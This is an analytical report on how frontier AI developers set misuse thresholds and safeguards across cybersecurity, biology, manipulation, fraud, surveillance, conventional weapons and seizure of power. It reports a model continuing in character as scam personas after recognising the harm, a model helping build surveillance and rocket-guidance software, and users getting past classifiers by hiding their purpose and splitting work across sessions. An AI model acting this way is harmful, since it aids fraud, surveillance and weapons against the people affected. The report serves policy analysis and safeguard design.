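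Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could release such a model widely, and would try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. Nine weeks later it released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers meant to block most offensive security work. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of its wider access scheme for security professionals.

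OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical ability in Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks on both.

The Critical rating delayed Astra's public release but did not prevent it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ordinary users got a version with strict cyber safeguards, while a small group of testers got the advanced abilities first. Vetted defenders were to get them later through Daybreak Blue, the more permissive setting. Astra completed 7.4% of tasks involving simulated attacks under the standard safeguards and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. Even with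 Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests, so vetting removes only some of the restrictions.

OpenAI has not rated any model Critical in biology. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers tests for Critical ability in biology and cybersecurity, and the November models kept Astra's ratings.

Google DeepMind has taken similar steps. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, says that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. On 17 April the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains to its framework, which it had revised the previous September (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a trusted access programme called Fairwind. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports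 that Google used Fairwind at the end of October to give vetted cyber defenders the first access to another model.

### What each explanation predicted

None of the explanations came with a forecast for 2026, so the predictions in the table are inferences from the reasoning behind each one.

| Explanation | When and why cybersecurity should catch up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | When models make very damaging attacks much more likely | Safeguards grew soon after hacking ability jumped |
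| Measurability | Early, because hacking has the best tests | It came second, though the Critical decision was quick |
| Suitability for filtering | When filters can separate attackers from defenders, or developers can vet users | Vetting grew, but Anthropic also used a very broad filter |
| Government demand | After officials ask for it | The first steps came before the main public demands |
| Shared advisers | After the companies' shared experts and forums turn to it | OpenAI's threshold came two years before the Forum's paper on the subject |

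The expected-harm explanation fits the timing best. It also helps explain why OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity came almost seven months after its first in biology, because the cyber threshold is more demanding. A model is rated High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, but in cybersecurity it has to develop working attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist a complex, stealthy intrusion. If OpenAI had set the cyber threshold at helping a novice with a known attack, its models might well have crossed it before the biology threshold.

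The difference makes sense if OpenAI was judging risks by their worst outcome, since a novice with a known pathogen could kill far more people than a novice with known malware. But expected harm also includes frequent, smaller harms, which had little to do with the safeguards of 2026. OpenAI planned Astra's cyber safeguards around three catastrophes: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems costing billions of dollars. These don't include ordinary fraud, which does much of the damage people already suffer from cybercrime. OpenAI's choices therefore fit a ranking by worst case better than one by expected harm.

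The measurability explanation predicts the wrong order, but it may explain the speed of the later decisions. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical in hacking. In biology, it still described its High rating as precautionary 14 months after first applying it. Astra passed three of the four tests for that level, but OpenAI thought two of them might have become too easy to be informative, and it said that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion. Good tests don't always settle the matter quickly, though, since the first High rating in cybersecurity was also precautionary.

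The filtering explanation accounts for the kind of safeguards developers chose better than it accounts for their timing. Anthropic didn't yet have filters it trusted for Mythos Preview, so it controlled who could use the model. OpenAI introduced trusted access alongside its first High safeguards for hacking. Both choices make sense when attackers and defenders make the same requests. But Anthropic evidently didn't wait for cybersecurity to become easy to filter. It then released Fable 5 with a wider safety margin than it had used on earlier models, knowing that this would block more legitimate work.

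The shared advisers seem to have followed the companies. OpenAI had been tracking hacking since 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum published its report on cyber thresholds, based on discussions among its member firms, in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity. After Mythos Preview, the companies also worked more with a different group of experts. Anthropic worked with its Glasswing partners, many of which are software and security companies, to draft a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, so a jailbreak that exposed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would get the lowest rating today. If biosecurity experts were the main reason that cybersecurity came second, their influence was too weak to keep it there once the models improved.

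### A change in capability or a change in politics

AI models' hacking ability and political pressure both rose within a few months, but the dates help to separate their effects. OpenAI gave its first High rating four months before President Trump's June order on the cyber capabilities of frontier models, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview eight weeks before the order. Officials may have influenced these decisions in private. Anthropic said in April that it had been in ongoing discussions with the US government about Mythos Preview, but those discussions could start only once it had such a model.

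Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He is an independent software developer with no obvious political reason to accept it, but he wrote on the day of the announcement, before outsiders could check much of what Anthropic had said.

Politics clearly mattered from June. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, and OpenAI limited who could use GPT-5.6, and when, at the government's request. But OpenAI didn't raise its published rating of that model's danger, which stayed at High.

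Astra is harder to interpret, because OpenAI rated it after the government had intervened and after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face. Either political pressure or a real jump in ability would have led to a higher rating for hacking and the same rating for biology. The test results are better evidence than the ratings, and the table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on three cyber tests and on three of the four biological tests for Critical ability.

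| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking apart compiled software, solved within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | None stated |
| Breaking out of restricted systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | None stated |
| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | None stated |
| Predicting how well altered viral shells package | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
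| Predicting protein function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting virus–host interactions | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra was much better than its predecessor at hacking but only slightly better, if at all, on most of these biological tests. This is strong evidence that its abilities had changed. However, its biological skills did improve in some areas. When SecureBio asked models to reproduce biological AI systems from published papers, a version of Astra without biological safeguards reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. The tests may also explain some of the difference between the two fields, since a jump in hacking ability is easier to see.

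The rating still required judgment. Irregular, the outside security company, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI based the Critical rating largely on its own experts' trials, which included hardened targets. A company under less pressure might have waited for more evidence. But the rating meant delays, extra monitoring and more inconvenience for users, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to avoid it.

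### Why Anthropic's strictest cyber measure had no threshold

Concern about biological weapons led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In April 2026, it took the stricter step of keeping Mythos Preview from the public because of concern about hacking. However, Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold that could have required this step, and the announcement of Project Glasswing doesn't mention the policy.

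A company's thresholds are an unreliable guide to where it will make its largest sacrifices. Judging by Anthropic's thresholds alone, a reader would have greatly underestimated the priority it gave to preventing hacking. Google DeepMind had a threshold for manipulation, but this didn't lead to strong refusals.

The missing threshold is still a drawback. Anthropic explained why it withheld Mythos Preview, but no published rule specified how good at hacking a model had to be before the company would withhold it, or which safeguards would be enough for a public release. Anthropic made both decisions at its own discretion and could decide differently next time.

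OpenAI had published its criteria for Critical ability and its rules for such models well before it built Astra, so outsiders could check its decisions against them. But its leaders still had to judge whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough, and they decided that Astra's did. OpenAI, which had a cyber threshold, released its model within a month of the first warning, while Anthropic, which had none, waited nine weeks and then released different models. That comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic faced the problem first and OpenAI had already spent six months strengthening its cyber safeguards. Even so, a threshold seems to affect when a company has to decide more than what it decides.

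### Whether biology is the next field to secure

Some people in the industry now talk as if cybersecurity had come before biology. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’* summarises a report that AI executives and biosecurity experts increasingly think biology "may be the next field, after cyber security" that developers will need to secure. According to the brief, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are doing more work on biological tests and access controls.

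Biology got its safeguards first, but the concern has since changed. The safeguards of 2025 were mostly meant to stop novices from making known weapons, while the report is about future models that could help users create novel viruses. OpenAI is developing four detailed scenarios to prepare for a model with Critical ability in biology. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, which helped it extend the list of safeguards it is considering. So far there is little sign of a jump in biology like the one in hacking. SecureBio found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra compared with earlier models, and no distinct step change.

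Biological safeguards also became stricter while attention was on hacking. Without its outer filters, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of OpenAI's most severe biological test requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, and to 97.0% of dual-use ones, up from 91.1%. It was also slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced wider access to the company's life-sciences model for vetted developers and US government partners working on defences against biological threats. In June, Anthropic introduced its broadest biology filter so far in the same model as its new cyber classifiers.

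Safeguards have grown in both fields, but faster in cybersecurity. OpenAI's formal ratings of the two fields have reversed. Anthropic made its most drastic single decision over hacking but still has no threshold for it. Google's public documents don't show which field it guards more strictly.

A model that reached Critical in biology would be a better test of which danger developers take more seriously. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its cyber rating. If it held back a model with a comparable biology rating for much longer, that would suggest that biology still has priority. A head start can help defenders in both fields, but defences against a pandemic take much longer to put in place than software repairs, which would be a good reason for the longer delay. Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had similar tools, and the maintainers of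 OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel had fixed the flaws Anthropic described by the time it announced them.

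## Which kinds of misuse are thinly covered

Biology and hacking now have thresholds, real-time classifiers and published safeguard tests at one or more of the three companies. Most other kinds of misuse lack at least one of these, though there is usually some protection against them. The table shows what the companies have announced.

| Kind of misuse | Threshold | Real-time classifier | Main protection otherwise |
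|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | All three, shared with other weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI | Same safeguards as biology |
| Manipulation | Google DeepMind | None announced | Monitoring and account bans |
| Fraud | None | Unclear at Anthropic | Monitoring, bans, banks and app stores |
| Mass surveillance | None | None announced | Monitoring and bans |
| Conventional weapons | None | Anthropic | Monitoring, bans and export controls |
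| Seizing political power | None for misuse | None announced | Refusal training and general usage rules |

### The ranking within CBRN

Coverage is uneven even within the CBRN category. Anthropic currently prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its main analysis because obtaining the materials is a bigger obstacle than knowing how to build them. It ranks chemical weapons below biological ones, arguing that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, which would give authorities chances to detect the campaign before it became catastrophic.

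If the police had a 20% chance of stopping the attackers after each attack, the attackers would have about a 13% chance of completing ten attacks and about a 0.2% chance of completing 30. But people would still die in the early attacks, and the police can fail to detect the attackers. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and the police had not stopped the cult when it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later. The two attacks killed about 20 people. The case supports Anthropic's view of how much harm chemical weapons do, but it does not support the company's confidence that someone would notice in time.

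Anthropic's testing follows the same ranking. Its February summary of Claude's chemical and biological abilities contained only biological tests. Its bug bounty pays up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak and has attracted more than 100 active participants a month, but they may test their attacks on only eight questions, all biological. The bounty therefore provides little evidence about how well current classifiers block chemical questions, though Anthropic's researchers tested an early classifier on chemical weapons.

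In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay for *Time*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that developers and their advisers rely too heavily on one scenario, a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this leaves states and terrorist groups under-examined. They also want separate tests for explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents that don't spread, because a test about viruses can't replace them. Making sarin, for example, takes entirely different steps from making a virus. They warn that AI could also help people evade export controls and hide their tracks.

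The argument for testing chemistry separately is sound, because a model could be poor at virology and good at chemistry, and a company that tested only virology would not find out. The suggestion that someone planning a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one is less convincing. Aum Shinrikyo did the reverse, turning to sarin after its biological weapons failed.

Anthropic has filled some of these gaps. Its category for novel weapons already covered teams backed by experts, and it has since had chemists rate its models and added a classifier for high-yield explosives. States remain a weak point because its security standard for model weights does not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company.

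Toxins are another weak point, since Anthropic's biological classifier failed to block two toxin projects. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would help with scientists the company can identify, but it would still have to decide which toxin questions everyone else may ask.

Hersman and Nelson think companies can't solve the problem alone, because companies lack classified intelligence and governments lack data on suspicious users. They propose joint teams of people with security clearances. Anthropic's nuclear classifier suggests this can work, at least when an agency is willing to turn its secrets into a list a company may use.

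### Manipulation

Of the three, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and it calls that threshold exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm could reasonably follow. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives two reasons against costly security measures: the harm develops more slowly than in other domains, and society has defences against it. Even so, Google recommends the same security for the model's weights as it does at its thresholds for CBRN weapons and hacking.

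Judging by its table of contents, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about 15 pages assessing the model's ability to manipulate people, compared with 12 on CBRN weapons and seven on hacking. But the sections on how well the misuse safeguards work cover only weapons and hacking. Google's framework requires extra safeguards only once a model reaches a threshold, which may explain the omission. When a reporter asked what Google was doing to limit the danger, a representative mentioned two ways to measure manipulation rather than prevent it. These were tracking the ability and running new tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

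Measuring manipulation also takes a lot of work. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies in which Google's researchers told a model to manipulate volunteers. The model was least effective on health, and success in one area did not predict success in another, so a developer can't test a model on investment decisions and assume that the result applies to elections. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has set limits despite this difficulty. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and persuasion is one of the seven areas it covers.

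The EU Code requires developers to assess manipulation, but OpenAI still relies mainly on monitoring after release, and Anthropic on usage rules, investigations and bans. The strongest argument for this lighter treatment is that nobody can clearly define which political persuasion counts as misuse, since campaigners, charities and newspaper columnists all try to change minds. A classifier that blocked persuasive political writing would make an AI company a censor, and its mistakes could silence people with legitimate grievances.

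That is a good reason not to filter arguments, but a weaker reason to tolerate deception about who is making them. Anthropic found a commercial platform, linked to a company in Istanbul, that targeted voters in Malaysia and managed about 1,000 fake social media accounts. Claude refused some of the work, including after it identified one document as political defamation material, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In Bangladesh, one person rotated among 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. A developer could look for networks of fake personas without judging anyone's politics.

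The social defences Google points to include a free press and fair elections, which successful manipulation could damage. The slower pace of the harm also gives society time to respond only if people notice it.

### Fraud

Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover most fraud. Anthropic puts scams, financial crime and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets outside their scope unless the scam also involves something like malware. It says separate classifiers block some out-of-scope activities and that it doesn't consider others harmful, but it doesn't specify which, so outsiders can't tell how much fraud it filters in real time.

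Fraud has a smaller worst case than a pandemic, and banks, payment companies, app stores and the police already work against it. Fraud is also hard to recognise from the text alone. A message asking a customer to confirm a payment may come from a bank or a thief. A strict filter would block many ordinary businesses, and scammers could still write the messages themselves.

But many smaller frauds can together do enormous damage. GovAI estimates that individuals already lose about $200 billion a year to cybercrime, and AI lets a small group deceive far more people at once. In the dating-app case, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress.

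The operator had told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to avoid video calls. An account that gives such instructions to thousands of personas deserves human review, even if no single message looks criminal. A developer could act on that kind of signal without filtering every romantic conversation. Anthropic reported the case to other AI developers and to Apple and Google, whose app stores may be better placed to stop the next version.

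### Mass surveillance

None of the three companies has a threshold for helping a government or business watch a population. Anthropic's usage policy forbids surveillance and profiling without consent, and the company bans accounts it catches doing either. Bans work poorly once the software exists. In Mali, Claude helped a developer engineer a nationwide monitoring system, which kept running after Anthropic banned the developer. The system no longer checked for a warrant before writing an intelligence dossier on a phone number.

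Developers have a plausible reason not to block surveillance work automatically. Phone networks need software that handles call records, courts authorise some surveillance, and journalists search public data to expose wrongdoing. A classifier would have to determine whether the user had legal authority, often under another country's law. Surveillance also rarely causes thousands of deaths in one event, so it doesn't fit thresholds that companies wrote for sudden catastrophes.

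Misuse for surveillance may deserve more attention under Anthropic's own criteria. The company favours preventing threats that are hard to respond to, and banning an account doesn't disable a surveillance system the user has already built. Some requests are also easier to recognise as misuse than others. Asking for a database of phone calls could be routine, but asking for software that skips a warrant check or sorts dissidents by their politics is much harder to explain innocently.

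### Conventional weapons

Anthropic is expanding its coverage of conventional weapons, which neither OpenAI nor Google lists among the dangers its framework tracks. In September, Anthropic said it had recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It had also built tests of whether a model can locate people from fragments of information or engineer a drone to hit a moving target, and found that models were steadily improving at both. It did not announce a threshold or publish a test of how well the new classifiers resist attack.

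A rocket or drone usually kills far fewer people than a pandemic could, and its maker needs hardware that export controls may restrict. The software is also dual-use, because an autopilot for a weapon is similar to one for a survey drone. Anthropic doesn't object to all military customers, since it supplies Claude to users with security clearances on the US government's classified networks. Whether it objects often depends on who the user is, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't establish that.

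However, some attackers already have the hardware. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that had rocket parts and used Claude in place of human engineers to write guidance software. One instance of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the users hid their purpose and split the work across sessions. They test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude to work out why.

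In that case, the group seems to have needed knowledge more than materials. The same condition leads Anthropic to prioritize biological weapons over nuclear ones. Conventional weapons have a much smaller possible death toll, but people are already using them in wars. Even so, filters can't easily catch requests that look ordinary. Another user, in Russia, asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches to obtain goods for defence customers, and Anthropic acknowledges that each request seemed mundane.

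### Seizing political power

No company has a misuse threshold for helping someone seize political power. Anthropic comes closest in its category for automated research, where it warns that rapid progress under human control could disrupt the balance of power within and between nations. A model falls into this category if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons and AI. In February, Anthropic judged the risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from being able to do this. But a model that was good at surveillance, propaganda and administration might be enough for someone planning a coup, even if it fell short of that research ability.

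There are fair reasons for the gap. Nobody is known to have taken over a country with AI, so developers have no past case to test against. Drafting an emergency decree or planning where to send police can also be ordinary government work. And classifiers are a poor defence against the people best placed to misuse power. Anthropic doesn't require them for its product on secret government networks, and a company's leaders could turn them off for themselves.

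Still, the harm could be enormous and very hard to reverse. A person who seizes power by force normally needs many soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. If AI did enough of their work, their refusal would matter less. In a few small cases, states already need fewer people because of AI. A single consultant used Claude to engineer Mali's monitoring system, and a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, which once took many teams. These cases aren't coups, but they suggest that developers should test whether their models would help someone carry one out.

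### Neglected harms and ordinary enforcement

A harm can be missing from a frontier framework without being neglected. Child sexual abuse material has no capability threshold because developers forbid it however capable the model is. The law defines it fairly clearly, almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for it, and US law requires online companies to report apparent cases to a national clearing house. Anthropic tests its models on child safety before release, and King says Google does child safety testing separately from its manipulation research. These measures can still fail, but a capability threshold would do little to improve them.

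Coverage of fraud is only partly thin. Fraud is illegal almost everywhere and many institutions fight it, but AI developers publish little about how much of it they stop. Manipulation gets more research than fraud, but most of the published work is about what models can do, not how well safeguards prevent it. Conventional weapons now get somewhat more than ordinary enforcement, because Anthropic has classifiers and tests for them.

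Mass surveillance and the seizure of power are arguably the most neglected kinds of misuse. Ordinary enforcement depends on a government that wants to stop the crime, but in these cases the government may be committing it. An AI company may then be one of the few organisations able to refuse to help, and it can't count on the local police or courts to act if its safeguards fail.

### What wider coverage would cost

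More classifiers would block more harmless requests. In early 2026, Anthropic's newest design for weapons-related questions would have refused about 0.05% of real traffic. Five more classifiers, equally accurate and covering separate subjects, would raise the total to about 0.3%. The real figure would probably be higher, because far more people write about politics or analyse data than ask about weapons. Anthropic already blocks some harmless security work to keep a safety margin against hacking, and a similar margin around politics would be much harder to defend.

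Extra computing might be a smaller problem, since the newest classifiers need little of it, but adding staff is harder. Anthropic manually vets the users who are exempt from its biological classifiers. In February, one life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them outside government networks. In a similar scheme for surveillance software, staff might have to assess phone companies, police forces and newspapers around the world. They would need to understand local law as well as the technology.

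Monitoring after the fact also takes work, even though it doesn't block anyone at the time. Anthropic said in February that it had reduced its emphasis on such monitoring for known chemical and biological weapons because the results weren't actionable enough. Its other investigations have been more productive, including those that uncovered the influence and surveillance operations. But they require the company to keep conversations long enough to examine them, which reduces the privacy of users who have done nothing wrong.

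Developers also have limited attention, and Anthropic's worry about "spreading ourselves thin" is a good argument against writing a full risk assessment for every harm. It is a weaker argument against measures that take less work, such as publishing how often a model helps with a fixed set of fraud or surveillance requests. Publishing these rates would give outsiders some idea of which gaps matter without requiring a classifier for each one.

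### Whether biological safeguards have carried over

Anthropic also hoped that concentrating on a few threats would produce safeguards it could partly reuse, and it has reused a good deal. After activating its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, it added others for nuclear questions, hacking and explosives. It runs its biological bug bounty through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers, and now also uses HackerOne to collect cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It offers trusted access in both biology and cybersecurity, while OpenAI uses one real-time monitor for both.

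Safeguards developed for biology have transferred best to areas where a developer can list dangerous subjects and often recognise them in a single exchange. They have worked much less well for fraud, surveillance and procurement, where each request may be harmless and the danger depends on the user's purpose. Anthropic has not extended its misuse thresholds to any of the new subjects. The work on biology has been useful for other subjects, but a company that had started with hacking might have built much the same tools.

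Methods used against other kinds of misuse may now be spreading to biological safeguards. After reviewing its five biological cases, Anthropic concluded that it also needs information about accounts and institutions, and records of past conversations, to judge whether a scientist is a legitimate user. Its investigators already use this kind of evidence against influence operations. In one case, they traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account through the sites' shared infrastructure. Similar checks could help find a biological project that someone has split across several accounts.
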